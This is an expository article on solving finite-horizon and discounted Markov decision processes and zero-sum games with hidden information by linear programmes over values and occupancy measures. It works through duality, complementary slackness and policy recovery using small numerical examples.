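# Linear programmes over occupancy measures for sequential decisions and zero-sum games with hidden information

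## Sequential decisions, hidden information and linear programming

In a sequential decision problem, a decision maker acts several times, and each action affects both the immediate reward and the situations that can arise later. Restocking a warehouse every week and playing a hand of poker are examples. A policy is a complete plan of action for such a problem. An occupancy measure describes a policy by listing, for every point in time, the probability of being in each situation and taking each action there. These probabilities obey linear equations, and the expected reward is a weighted sum of them. Linear programming, the standard technique for maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints, can therefore find a best policy. Wolter and Sutter (2025), in *A Two-Timescale Primal-Dual Framework for Reinforcement Learning via Online Dual Variable Guidance*, date the idea to work by Manne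 in 1960.

The method also applies to problems in which the decision maker cannot see the true situation, and to games between two opponents who each hold private information. Describing these cases requires some vocabulary from game theory.

### Visible states, hidden states and opponents

The basic model is the Markov decision process. The finite-horizon version has $T$ stages, $t = 0, \dots, T-1$, and $T is called the horizon. The initial state is random with distribution $b_0$. At each stage the decision maker sees the state $s$, picks an action $a$ and collects a reward $r_t(s,a)$. The system then moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $p_t(s' \mid s,a)$. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the current state and action but not on earlier ones.

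A decision rule gives the probability of each action in every state at one stage, and a policy is one decision rule per stage (Mifrani and Noll, 2025, *Linear programming for finite-horizon vector-valued Markov decision processes*). The usual aim is to maximise the expected total reward. A single decision maker with this aim never has to randomise. The expected reward is linear in the action probabilities at a state, so some single action does at least as well as any mixture (Garrido-Merchán, 2026, *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*).

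In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the decision maker does not see the state, only signals whose probabilities depend on it. The policy must therefore use the history of all actions and observations so far, $h_t = (a_0, z_1, \dots, a_{t-1}, z_t)$, where $z$ denotes an observation. A decision rule needs action probabilities for every history. With three actions and two possible signals, there are 6 histories after one stage and 7,776 after five.

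A single decision maker can compress the history into a belief, the probability distribution over hidden states given that history. In Garrido-Merchán's example, an object is in one of two rooms, and a sensor indicates the correct room 85% of the time. If both rooms are equally likely at first, one reading of "left" raises the probability of the left room to 0.85, and a second raises it to about 0.97. However long the history, the decision maker needs only the current probabilities of the two rooms to make later decisions.

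The third model adds an opponent. In a two-player zero-sum partially observable stochastic game (zero-sum POSG), both players choose actions at every stage. The hidden state and the pair of actions determine the reward and the probability of each next state, and each player receives private observations. Player 2's reward is always minus player 1's. Games with alternating moves also fit, because the player who is not moving can have a single dummy action, as in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* (Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues, 2019).

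Beliefs are much less helpful in zero-sum games with hidden information. Suppose only player 1 sees the result of a fair coin flip, then bets with probability 0.8 after heads and 0.2 after tails. If player 2 knows this policy and sees a bet, player 2 should believe the coin landed heads with probability 0.8. But if player 1 always bets, that probability is 0.5. So player 2 needs player 1's policy to compute a belief, but doesn't know it. Policies in these games are therefore still defined on private histories.

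### Value and exploitability

When a player's reward depends on an unknown opponent, the standard aim is to maximise the reward the player can guarantee. In a one-stage example, each player picks left or right without seeing the other's choice. Player 2 pays player 1 three units if both pick left, one unit if both pick right, and nothing otherwise.

If player 1 picks left with probability $p$, the expected payment is $3p$ when player 2 picks left and $1-p$ when player 2 picks right. Player 2's best response to this policy is the choice with the smaller expected payment, so player 1 is guaranteed the smaller of the two amounts. This guarantee is largest when they are equal, at $p = 1/4$, where it is $3/4$. The same calculation for player 2 shows that player 2 can keep the expected payment to at most $3/4$ by also picking left with probability $1/4$.

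That the two numbers agree is no accident. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers every finite two-player zero-sum game in which the players may randomise:

$$\max_{\pi_1} \min_{\pi_2} J(\pi_1,\pi_2) \;=\; \min_{\pi_2} \max_{\pi_1} J(\pi_1,\pi_2),$$

where $J$ is player 1's expected total reward. The common number is the value of the game. A pair of policies that attains it from both sides is a Nash equilibrium, so neither player gains by switching alone.

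*Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) defines the exploitability of a player 1 policy in the usual way, as the value of the game minus the policy's payoff against a best-responding opponent. In the left–right game, a player 1 who tosses a fair coin guarantees only 0.5, so the exploitability is 0.25. A player 2 who does the same may lose 1.5, which is 0.75 more than the value of the game.

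Papers do not all report the same number. *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (2025) adds up the two players' best-response payoffs, which gives 1 for this pair of coin-tossers. *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques* (2026) and the widely used game-research library in *OpenSpiel* (2019) take the average, which would give 0.5. Anyone comparing benchmark figures across papers has to check for this factor of two. The value of the game cancels out in both the sum and the average, so both can be computed without knowing it in advance.

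### Kuhn's theorem

The minimax theorem applies most directly to a table of payoffs with one row for each of player 1's deterministic plans and one column for each of player 2's. In a game with several stages, a deterministic plan fixes one action for every history, so the table becomes very large. Ten histories with two actions each give 1,024 plans, whereas the action probabilities for those histories are only twenty numbers.

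Kuhn proved in 1953 that if a player has perfect recall, that is, never forgets an earlier action or observation, then the shorter description, with one action distribution per history, can produce the same distribution over outcomes as any random mixture over plans. To find the action distribution at a history, we keep only the plans whose earlier actions agree with that history. The probability of an action is then the share of the remaining weight on plans that take that action there.

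The replacement requires perfect recall, as a one-player example in *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) shows. A player chooses $a$ or $b$, and then $c$ or $d$, having forgotten the first choice. The mixture to be replaced puts probability ½ on "$a$ then $c$" and ½ on "$b$ then $d$". A player who remembered the first choice could reproduce this mixture by tossing a coin between $a$ and $b$, then playing $c$ after $a$ and $d$ after $b$. The forgetful player chooses $a$ with probability $p$ and must choose $c$ with the same probability $q$ after either first move. Never playing "$a$ then $d$" requires $p(1-q) = 0$, so either $p = 0$, which rules out "$a$ then $c$", or $q = 1$, which rules out "$b$ then $d$". *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) states that the replacement is always possible exactly when the game has perfect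 recall.

A player's history in a zero-sum POSG contains everything that player has done and seen, so perfect recall holds automatically. *Conservative Policy Iteration for Zero-Sum POSGs* (Escudie, Sabatelli and Dibangoye, 2026) can therefore write the minimax equation directly over policies that assign action probabilities to histories.

### Linear programmes, duality and prices

A linear programme maximises or minimises a weighted sum of variables subject to linear equations and inequalities. Suppose a bakery makes $x$ trays of bread, which earn 5 each, and $y$ trays of cake, which earn 4. Bread takes two oven hours and one sack of flour per tray. Cake takes one oven hour, one sack of flour and one bag of sugar. The bakery has 8 oven hours, 5 sacks and 4 bags:

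$$\max\; 5x + 4y \quad \text{subject to} \quad 2x + y \le 8,\quad x + y \le 5,\quad y \le 4,\quad x, y \ge 0.$$

The best plan is $x = 3$, $y = 2$, which earns 23.

Now imagine a buyer who wants the bakery's whole stock, at prices $u$ per oven hour, $v$ per sack and $w$ per bag. The bakery will only sell if the inputs of each tray fetch at least what the tray would earn. The buyer's problem is a second linear programme, the dual of the first:

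$$\min\; 8u + 5v + 4w \quad \text{subject to} \quad 2u + v \ge 5,\quad u + v + w \ge 4,\quad u, v, w \ge 0.$$

Its solution is $u = 1$, $v = 3$, $w = 0$, and the bill is again 23. By strong duality, the best values of the two programmes are equal whenever both have feasible solutions. The prices also show what more stock would be worth. With a ninth oven hour, the bakery can switch to four trays of bread and one of cake and earn 24, one more than before. A sixth sack of flour raises earnings by 3, and more sugar adds nothing.

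Part of the reason is a short chain of inequalities in von Stengel (2022), *Zero-Sum Games and Linear Programming Duality*. At any acceptable prices, revenue is at most the value of the inputs used, which is at most the value of the whole stock. When revenue equals the value of the whole stock, all three amounts are equal, which gives complementary slackness. Any input left over has price zero, like the two spare bags of sugar, and the bakery makes only goods whose inputs are worth exactly what the good earns. For example, if the price of cake drops to 2, the bakery bakes four trays of bread and no cake. An oven hour is then worth 2.5 and flour nothing, so a tray of cake would use inputs worth 2.5 to earn 2. In a Markov decision process, the quantities are frequencies of visits, and the prices are the values of states, meaning the expected reward still to come.

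Duality also proves the minimax theorem. In the left–right game, player 1 maximises a guarantee $g$ subject to $g \le 3p$ and $g \le 1-p$, with $p$ between 0 and 1. Player 2's problem of minimising the worst-case payment is the dual programme, so the two optimal values are equal. According to von Stengel, von Neumann already suspected a close link between duality and the minimax theorem in October 1947, when George Dantzig visited to explain his new ideas on linear programming and von Neumann lectured him on duality. Deriving duality from the minimax theorem is harder. Dantzig's 1951 proof needed an extra assumption, and von Stengel gives a complete proof.

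### Frequencies instead of action probabilities

If the variables are the action probabilities themselves, the expected payoff multiplies probabilities from different stages; *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014) writes it out as a polynomial. Suppose a player can walk away from a first door with 2 units, or open it and find a second door. Opening the second door yields 10 units, and stopping there yields nothing. If the player opens the first door with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$, the expected payoff is $2(1-p) + 10pq$. At $p = q = 0$ the player gets 2, and no small change to $p$ and $q$ improves on that, so a method that climbs in small steps can get stuck far below the best payoff of 10. The alternative is to use frequencies of visits as the variables. Let $f_1$ be the probability of walking away, $f_2$ of opening both doors and $f_3$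 of stopping at the second. The single variable $f_2$ replaces the product $pq$, so the payoff is $2f_1 + 10f_2$, subject to $f_1 + f_2 + f_3 = 1$, and any shift of probability from $f_1$ to $f_2$ raises it. For Markov decision processes in general, Mifrani and Noll show that the expected total reward is linear in such frequencies, and linear flow constraints connect the stages by requiring that whatever probability enters a state leaves it through the actions taken there.

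### Terms that are easy to confuse

Three quantities have similar names or formulas, and the betting example shows how they differ. One is the occupancy measure, which gives the actual probability of reaching each situation and taking each action there. In the example, heads followed by a bet has probability $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$.

The realisation weight of the same sequence is 0.8, because it multiplies only the player's own action probabilities, leaving out the coin and the opponent's actions. If player 2 then raises half the time, and player 1 calls the raise with probability 0.5, player 1's weight for the whole sequence is $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, while its actual probability is only 0.1. Realisation weights need not add up to one, because betting and not betting have total weight 1 after heads and 1 after tails. *Computational Complexity of Computing a Quasi-Proper Equilibrium* (2021)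 notes that the payoff in a two-player game is linear in each player's weights when the other's stay fixed, and the sequence-form programme for solving whole games relies on this linearity.

An occupancy state is a distribution over hidden states and both players' histories at a single stage, not an occupancy measure over all stages. Right after player 1's move in the example, it assigns probability 0.4 to heads with a bet, 0.1 to heads without one, 0.1 to tails with a bet and 0.4 to tails without. Neither player observes this distribution. Escudie and colleagues use it as the state for an imaginary central planner who knows both policies and works through the game stage by stage. Some authors define an occupancy state over the joint histories only, as in *HSVI can solve zero-sum Partially Observable Stochastic Games* (2022), where the version with hidden states is the "full occupancy state".

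Usage of "primal" and "dual" varies between papers. A Markov decision process leads to two linear programmes, one over the values of states and one over an occupancy measure, and each is the dual of the other. Wolter and Sutter, following Puterman's textbook, call the one over values the primal. Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, start from the one over occupancy measures and call the other its dual. "The dual variables" are therefore occupancy frequencies in the first paper and state values in the second. Calling them the value programme and the occupancy programme, after their variables, avoids this ambiguity.

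## Writing a Markov decision process as a linear programme

The value programme and the occupancy programme have the same optimal value, which is the largest expected total reward that any policy can collect over the $T$ stages. A small maintenance problem illustrates both. A machine is either good or bad, and it starts good. At each of two stages, its owner runs it or services it. Running a good machine yields a reward of 10 and leaves it good or bad with probability 0.5 each. Running a bad machine yields 2 and leaves it bad. Servicing yields 4 in either condition and makes the machine good.

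### Backward induction

The standard way to solve such a problem is to work backwards from the last stage. At stage 1 only the immediate reward matters, so the owner runs a good machine, earning 10, and services a bad one, earning 4. At stage 0 the owner adds the expected value of the next stage. Running the good machine is worth $10 + 0.5 \cdot 10 + 0.5 \cdot 4 = 17$ and servicing it is worth $4 + 10 = 14$, so the best plan starts by running the machine and earns 17 in expectation.

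In general, let $V_t(s)$ be the largest expected reward from stage $t$ onwards when the state is $s$. These values satisfy the Bellman equation,

$$V_t(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r_t(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p_t(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s') \Big\}, \qquad V_T(s) = 0,$$

and a policy that takes a maximising action in every state at every stage is optimal. Backward induction computes the values for $t = T-1$, then $T-2$, and so on down to 0. It also produces values for situations that never occur. A machine that was bad at stage 0 would be worth $2 + 4 = 6$ if run and $4 + 10 = 14$ if serviced, so $V_0(\text{bad}) = 14$.

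### The value programme

The maximum makes the Bellman equation nonlinear. But the maximum of several numbers is also the smallest number that is at least as large as each of them. One can therefore replace each equation by one linear inequality per action and push the values down as far as the inequalities allow:

$$\min_V \; \sum_s b_0(s)\, V_0(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_t(s) \ge r_t(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p_t(s' \mid s,a)\, V_{t+1}(s') \;\; \text{for all } t, s, a,$$

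again with $V_T = 0$. This is the value programme.

Any numbers $V_t(s)$ that satisfy the inequalities are at least as large as the true values. At the last stage, this holds because they are at least as large as every reward. One stage earlier, the right-hand sides contain these upper bounds, so the numbers there are also at least as large as the true values. Repeating the argument back to stage 0 shows that every feasible choice gives an upper bound on the optimal reward. The true values are themselves feasible, so the minimum is the optimal reward. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (Guo and Laurière, 2026) likewise describes the programme as a search for the lowest upper bound on the reward from the start.

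For the machine, the programme minimises $V_0(\text{good})$ subject to eight inequalities:

$$\begin{aligned}
V_0(\text{good}) &\ge 10 + 0.5\,V_1(\text{good}) + 0.5\,V_1(\text{bad}), & V_0(\text{good}) &\ge 4 + V_1(\text{good}),\\
V_0(\text{bad}) &\ge 2 + V_1(\text{bad}), & V_0(\text{bad}) &\ge 4 + V_1(\text{good}),\\
V_1(\text{good}) &\ge 10, & V_1(\text{good}) &\ge 4,\\
V_1(\text{bad}) &\ge 2, & V_1(\text{bad}) &\ge 4.
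\end{aligned}$$

The lowest possible stage-1 values are 10 and 4, and the first inequality then gives 17.

### Deriving the occupancy programme

In the bakery example, the dual programme had one price for each constraint. The value programme has one constraint for each stage, state and action, so its dual has a variable $x_t(s,a) \ge 0$ for each of these combinations. Chen and Wang (2016), in *Stochastic Primal-Dual Methods and Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning*, combine the objective and the weighted constraints in a single function, the Lagrangian:

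$$L(V,x) = \sum_s b_0(s) V_0(s) + \sum_{t,s,a} x_t(s,a) \Big[ r_t(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p_t(s' \mid s,a) V_{t+1}(s') - V_t(s) \Big].$$

If $V$ is feasible, every square bracket is zero or negative, so $L(V,x)$ is at most the objective of the value programme. Minimising $L$ over all $V$, feasible or not, can only lower the value further, so every choice of $x$ gives a lower bound on the optimal reward. The dual programme maximises this bound over $x$.

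To find the minimum over $V$, collect all the terms that contain the same value. $V_0(s)$ appears once with the factor $b_0(s)$ and once, negatively, for each action in $s$. A later value $V_t(s)$ appears positively wherever an action at stage $t-1$ can lead to $s$, and negatively for each action in $s$ itself:

$$\begin{aligned}
L(V,x) = \;& \sum_{t,s,a} x_t(s,a)\, r_t(s,a) + \sum_s V_0(s) \Big[ b_0(s) - \sum_a x_0(s,a) \Big] \\
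& + \sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \sum_s V_t(s) \Big[ \sum_{s',a'} p_{t-1}(s \mid s',a')\, x_{t-1}(s',a') - \sum_a x_t(s,a) \Big].
\end{aligned}$$

The values may be any real numbers. If one of the new brackets is positive, an enormous negative value drives $L$ to minus infinity, and if a bracket is negative, an enormous positive value does the same. Such an $x$ gives a useless bound. The bound is finite only if every bracket is zero, and then only the first sum remains. The best lower bound is therefore

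$$\max_{x \ge 0} \; \sum_{t,s,a} x_t(s,a)\, r_t(s,a)$$

subject to

$$\sum_a x_0(s,a) = b_0(s), \qquad \sum_a x_t(s,a) = \sum_{s',a'} p_{t-1}(s \mid s',a')\, x_{t-1}(s',a') \quad \text{for } t = 1, \dots, T-1.$$

This is the occupancy programme, and the equations are the flow constraints. The left-hand side of each equation is the total probability of the actions taken in state $s$ at stage $t$. The right-hand side is the probability of arriving in $s$, which comes from the initial distribution at stage 0 and from the previous stage afterwards. The frequencies $x_t(s,a) = \Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a)$ of any policy satisfy these equations, because both sides equal the probability of being in $s$ at stage $t$. Conversely, every solution of the flow constraints belongs to some policy, which is recovered by dividing $x_t(s,a)$ by $\sum_{a'} x_t(s,a')$ wherever that sum is positive. Adding up the equations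 over all states shows that the frequencies at each stage sum to 1, so the programme needs no separate normalisation constraint.

For the machine, the four flow constraints are

$$\begin{aligned}
x_0(\text{good},\text{run}) + x_0(\text{good},\text{service}) &= 1,\\
x_0(\text{bad},\text{run}) + x_0(\text{bad},\text{service}) &= 0,\\
x_1(\text{good},\text{run}) + x_1(\text{good},\text{service}) &= 0.5\,x_0(\text{good},\text{run}) + x_0(\text{good},\text{service}) + x_0(\text{bad},\text{service}),\\
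x_1(\text{bad},\text{run}) + x_1(\text{bad},\text{service}) &= 0.5\,x_0(\text{good},\text{run}) + x_0(\text{bad},\text{run}).
\end{aligned}$$

The best solution puts frequency 1 on running the good machine at stage 0. At stage 1 it puts 0.5 on running a good machine and 0.5 on servicing a bad one. The expected reward is $1 \cdot 10 + 0.5 \cdot 10 + 0.5 \cdot 4 = 17$. No solution can do better, because the value programme gave an upper bound of 17.

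### How large the programmes are

With $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions, the value programme has $|S|T$ variables and $|S||A|T$ inequalities. The occupancy programme has $|S||A|T$ variables and $|S|T$ equations, and also requires every frequency to be nonnegative. For the machine, the value programme has four variables and eight inequalities, and the occupancy programme has eight variables and four equations.

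A problem with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 50 stages has 50,000 values and 500,000 frequencies. The resulting programmes are large, but these counts are far smaller than the number of deterministic policies, which is 10 to the power of 50,000. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, says the most natural formulation would use the action probabilities as variables, but knows of no linear programme that does so.

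### Complementary slackness

The slack of a value inequality is its left-hand side minus its right-hand side. At the true values, the slack is the loss from taking the corresponding action once and acting optimally afterwards. The slacks and optimal frequencies for the machine are as follows.

| Stage | State | Action | Value of state | Worth of action | Slack | Frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
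| 0 | good | run | 17 | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | good | service | 17 | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| 0 | bad | run | 14 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| 0 | bad | service | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | good | run | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | good | service | 10 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 1 | bad | run | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | bad | service | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0.5 |

As with the bakery, one of the two quantities is zero in every row, here the slack or the frequency. An identity that Guo and Laurière prove explains where this complementary slackness comes from. Write $z_t(s,a)$ for the slack. For any $x$ that satisfies the flow constraints and any feasible $V$,

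$$\sum_s b_0(s) V_0(s) - \sum_{t,s,a} x_t(s,a)\, r_t(s,a) = \sum_{t,s,a} x_t(s,a)\, z_t(s,a).$$

A short proof of the identity sets two forms of the Lagrangian $L$ equal. The first form is the value objective minus the right-hand side of the identity. In the second, the flow constraints leave only the expected reward.

When $V$ is replaced by the true values, the identity splits a policy's shortfall into the losses from its individual mistakes. If the owner always runs the machine, the expected reward is $10 + 0.5 \cdot 10 + 0.5 \cdot 2 = 16$, one less than the optimum. The only mistake is running a bad machine at stage 1, which happens with probability 0.5 and lowers the expected reward by 2 when it does. An owner who services the good machine first and then runs it earns 14, and the shortfall of 3 is the slack of servicing the good machine.

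Both $x$ and $V$ are optimal exactly when the two objectives agree. The sum on the right is then zero, and so is each of its terms, because none can be negative. An optimal policy therefore takes an action with positive probability only where the value inequality is tight. An action whose inequality is tight may still never occur. For example, servicing a bad machine at stage 0 is optimal, but its frequency is zero because the machine starts good.

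### Values of unreached states

That same state causes a problem in the value programme. $V_0(\text{bad})$ has weight zero in the objective and does not appear on the right-hand side of any inequality, so it can take any value from 14 upwards in an optimal solution. A solver might return 100. Using that value to estimate the reward when the machine starts bad with probability 0.1 would give $0.9 \cdot 17 + 0.1 \cdot 100 = 25.3$, when the correct figure is 16.7.

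The wrong values can also lead to a bad policy. Suppose the machine is certain to start bad. The best plan is to service it and then run it, for a total of 14, so the machine is never bad at stage 1. The programme now minimises $V_0(\text{bad})$, which must be at least $2 + V_1(\text{bad})$ and at least $4 + V_1(\text{good}) = 14$, so $V_1(\text{bad})$ can lie anywhere between its true value of 4 and 12 without changing the optimum. At 12, running the bad machine at stage 0 seems to be worth $2 + 12 = 14$, the same as servicing it. An owner who settles the tie by running the machine earns only $2 + 4 = 6$. Grand-Clément gives a similar example with five states and an infinite horizon, where choosing the wrong one of two apparently equal actions halves the reward.

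A state that some optimal policy reaches has only one possible value, which is the policy's expected reward from that state onwards. This is because, by complementary slackness, the inequality holds with equality for each action the policy takes in that state and in every state that can follow.

To determine all the values, one can replace the initial distribution in the objective with positive weights on every state at every stage, as Chen and Wang do. If all the weights are 1, the machine's programme minimises the sum of the four values, and its only solution is the values 17, 14, 10 and 4, which sum to 45. Each flow constraint also gains an inflow of 1, as though a new machine in each condition arrived at each stage. The optimal frequencies are then 1 for running a good machine and 1 for servicing a bad one at stage 0, and 2.5 and 1.5 for the same actions at stage 1. The total reward is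 $10 + 4 + 25 + 6 = 45$. These frequencies no longer describe a single machine, but they are positive in every state and so identify an optimal action there.

If only the stage-0 states have positive weights, the linear programme might not determine the value of a later-stage state that no optimal policy reaches.

### Comparison with backward induction

Backward induction uses the same inequalities as the value programme but goes through them only once, from the last stage to the first. At stage $t$, it has already computed all the values at stage $t+1$, so it can evaluate every right-hand side and keep the largest for each state. A general linear-programming solver is not given this order, so it must either detect it or solve the programme without it.

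Grand-Clément estimates that updating all the values once takes about $|S|^2|A|$ arithmetic operations. For the problem with 1,000 states, 10 actions and 50 stages, this is 10 million operations per stage and 500 million in total. If every action can lead to every state, the linear programme has about 500 million transition probabilities among its coefficients, so just reading it once takes a solver a comparable amount of work.

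Backward induction gives a policy that is optimal from every state at every stage, including those the machine never reaches. Grand-Clément calls such a policy uniformly optimal and compares it to a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which players act optimally even in parts of the game that they never reach. The occupancy programme guarantees good actions only along the paths that occur from the given start.

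So there is little reason to prefer a linear programme for a plain Markov decision process with a finite horizon. It becomes useful when a requirement links different states or stages, such as a limit on how often the owner may service the machine. The programme can include this limit as one more linear constraint on the frequencies, whereas backward induction chooses each action separately.

### The discounted version

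Many texts study problems without a last stage, in which a reward $t$ stages in the future counts only $\gamma^t$ times as much, for some discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. If the rewards and transition probabilities do not change over time, one value per state is enough, and the two programmes become

$$\min_V \sum_s b_0(s) V(s) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a) V(s') \;\; \text{for all } s,a,$$

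$$\max_{x \ge 0} \sum_{s,a} x(s,a) r(s,a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_a x(s,a) = b_0(s) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} p(s \mid s',a')\, x(s',a') \;\; \text{for all } s.$$

Here $x(s,a)$ is the sum over all stages $t$ of the probability of being in $s$ and taking $a$, weighted by $\gamma^t$. These values add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ over all states and actions. Some papers, including *Efficient Global Planning in Large MDPs via Stochastic Primal-Dual Optimization* (Neu and Okolo, 2022), multiply them by $1-\gamma$ to obtain probabilities.

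If the machine runs forever with $\gamma = 0.5$, the values are 17.6 for a good machine and 12.8 for a bad one. Starting from a good machine, the optimal frequencies are 1.6 for running it when good and 0.4 for servicing it when bad. They add up to 2, and the reward is $1.6 \cdot 10 + 0.4 \cdot 4 = 17.6$. Undetermined values are easier to avoid than with a finite horizon because each state has the same value at all stages. A positive initial probability for every state is therefore enough to make the solution unique, as Neu and Okolo note.

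There is no last stage to work back from, so value iteration starts with arbitrary values and repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to all of them. Each round multiplies the guaranteed error bound by $\gamma$, so making the bound a thousand times smaller takes 66 rounds for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 688 for $\gamma = 0.99$. A linear-programming solver can find the exact solution, and Cevher (2025) notes in *Lecture 3* that its running time can be polynomial in the numbers of states and actions without growing with $1/(1-\gamma)$. This makes linear programming more attractive when the distant future matters.

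Another classic method, policy iteration, computes the values of the current policy, switches to better actions wherever it finds them, and repeats. Chen and Wang cite Ye's 2011 result that, for discounted problems, policy iteration is a form of the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programmes.

### Origins of the method

Alan Manne's *Linear Programming and Sequential Decisions*, published in *Management Science* in 1960, began as a 1959 Cowles Foundation discussion paper, *Linear Programming and Sequential Decision Models*. The unknowns in his linear programme are the joint probabilities $x_{ij}$ that the state is $i$ and the decision is $j$. Manne contrasted his infinite horizon with work by Dantzig and Radner. The published version used an example from inventory control. Manne suggested only that the technique might prove an efficient alternative to Bellman's equations,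 but he found the close relationship between dynamic and linear programming interesting in any case.

Manne sought to minimise the average cost per unit of time. D'Epenoux combined dynamic and linear programming for discounted costs in *A Probabilistic Production and Inventory Problem*, which appeared in English in 1963. Neu and Okolo credit the linear programming framework to Manne, d'Epenoux and a 1970 paper by Denardo. Denardo treated average rewards in processes that may leave some states for good.

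Sources disagree about which of the two programmes came first. In *The Linear Programming Approach*, Hernández-Lerma and Lasserre name De Ghellinck, d'Epenoux and Manne as the pioneers and write that the first papers rephrased the optimality equations, which leads to the value programme. Cevher also attributes the value programme to Manne. Manne's own summary contradicts this, because its variables are joint probabilities of states and decisions, as in an occupancy programme.

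*On the Optimality of Pure Strategies*, a short note on Manne's programme in the same 1960 issue of *Management Science*, proves that the decision maker need not randomise. The proof relies mainly on general properties of linear programmes.

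## From the solution back to a policy

A solver returns a list of frequencies, but the machine's owner needs to know what to do with a good or a bad machine at each stage. Write $x_t(s) = \sum_a x_t(s,a)$ for the total frequency of state $s$ at stage $t$. The recovery rule divides each frequency by this total,

$$\pi_t(a \mid s) = \frac{x_t(s,a)}{x_t(s)} \quad \text{if } x_t(s) > 0,$$

and allows any action probabilities where the total is zero. In the machine's best solution, servicing a bad machine at stage 1 has frequency 0.5 out of a total of 0.5, so the owner services it with probability 1.

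### Why the rule works

The first half of the proof is that every policy yields a feasible occupancy measure. This holds because both sides of each flow constraint equal the probability of being in that state at that stage. The argument doesn't require the action to depend only on the current state, so it also covers policies that use the whole history.

For the other half, take any feasible $x$, recover $\pi$ from it, and let $y_t(s)$ be the probability that $\pi$ is in state $s$ at stage $t$. At stage 0, $y_0(s) = b_0(s) = x_0(s)$. Suppose $y_t(s) = x_t(s)$ for every $s$ at some stage $t$. Where $x_t(s)$ is positive, the policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ with probability $x_t(s) \cdot x_t(s,a)/x_t(s) = x_t(s,a)$. Where $x_t(s)$ is zero, the policy never reaches $s$ at stage $t$, and every $x_t(s,a)$ is zero too. The state-action frequencies therefore agree at stage $t$, and the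 flow constraints give the same state probabilities at stage $t+1$. By induction, $\pi$ reproduces $x$, whatever it does in the states it never reaches.

Together, the two halves show that a policy using only the current state and stage can replace any history-dependent policy without changing the frequencies. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2024) calls this the Derman–Strauch lemma. The replacement has the same expected reward and satisfies the same linear limits on frequencies. The variance of the total reward, for example, may still differ, because the frequencies do not record how actions at different stages are correlated.

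The objective at $x$ equals the expected reward of the recovered policy, so the rule also works for nearly optimal solutions. Guo and Laurière state that a feasible solution within $\epsilon$ of the optimum gives a policy within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, and vice versa. This guarantee applies to the average reward over all possible runs from the start. In a plain Markov decision process, the shortfall is the sum of each action's frequency times its slack, so an action with frequency $f$ can lose up to $\epsilon/f$ when it occurs. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, a mistake that happens once in a thousand runs can reduce the reward by up to 10 when it happens.

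### Unreached states, rounding errors and ties

In a state with zero frequency, the rule divides zero by zero, so a program will report an error or a missing value unless the programmer has set a default. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) gives all actions equal probability in such states, and so do Ko, Tewari and Hong (2025), in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage*. This default does not reduce expected earnings if the model is right. But if the owner planned for a good machine and finds a bad one at stage 0, a coin toss between running and servicing earns 10 on average, whereas servicing earns 14. The same problem arises later if the plan assumes that servicing always works but it fails.

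Where a state's frequency is zero, the policy can use the maximising action from a single run of backward induction. The values from a linear-programming solver can be wrong in exactly these states, so they cannot replace that run. Giving every state an artificial inflow also works for a plain Markov decision process, but if some frequency is limited, the artificial arrivals would count towards the limit and distort the solution.

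Rounding makes unreached states harder to recognise. Solvers accept small violations of the constraints, often around one part in a million, so a frequency that should be zero may come back as $3 \times 10^{-9}$ for running and $1 \times 10^{-9}$ for servicing. Dividing each by their sum turns this noise into plausible-looking probabilities of 75% and 25%. If one of the frequencies is slightly negative, the "probabilities" can be 2 and −1. A typical sign of this problem is that, in states whose total is close to the tolerance, the action probabilities change completely with a different solver or a tighter tolerance. It is safest to set negative frequencies to zero and treat any state whose total is below a small threshold as unreached.

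The errors can also add up over the stages. If the violations of the flow constraints at stage $k$ sum to $\delta_k$, the recovered policy's frequencies at stage $t$ differ from the solver's by at most $\delta_0 + \dots + \delta_t$ in total. With 1,000 states, 50 stages and an error of $10^{-6}$ in every equation, the expected reward could be off by about 1.3 times the largest single-stage reward in the worst case, and with an error of $10^{-9}$ by about a thousandth of that reward. *Linear Programming for Large-Scale Markov Decision Problems* (2014) gives a performance bound that likewise includes terms for constraint violations, which are zero for feasible solutions. One can check a particular policy by applying it stage by stage from $b_0$ and computing its true frequencies and reward.

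Recovering a policy can also fail when the frequencies are estimated from data. Ko and colleagues construct an example with two states and two actions where the estimates give an optimal policy if the distribution of the data is known. A common method that instead fits a policy to reweighted actions from the recorded sample returns a suboptimal policy with constant probability.

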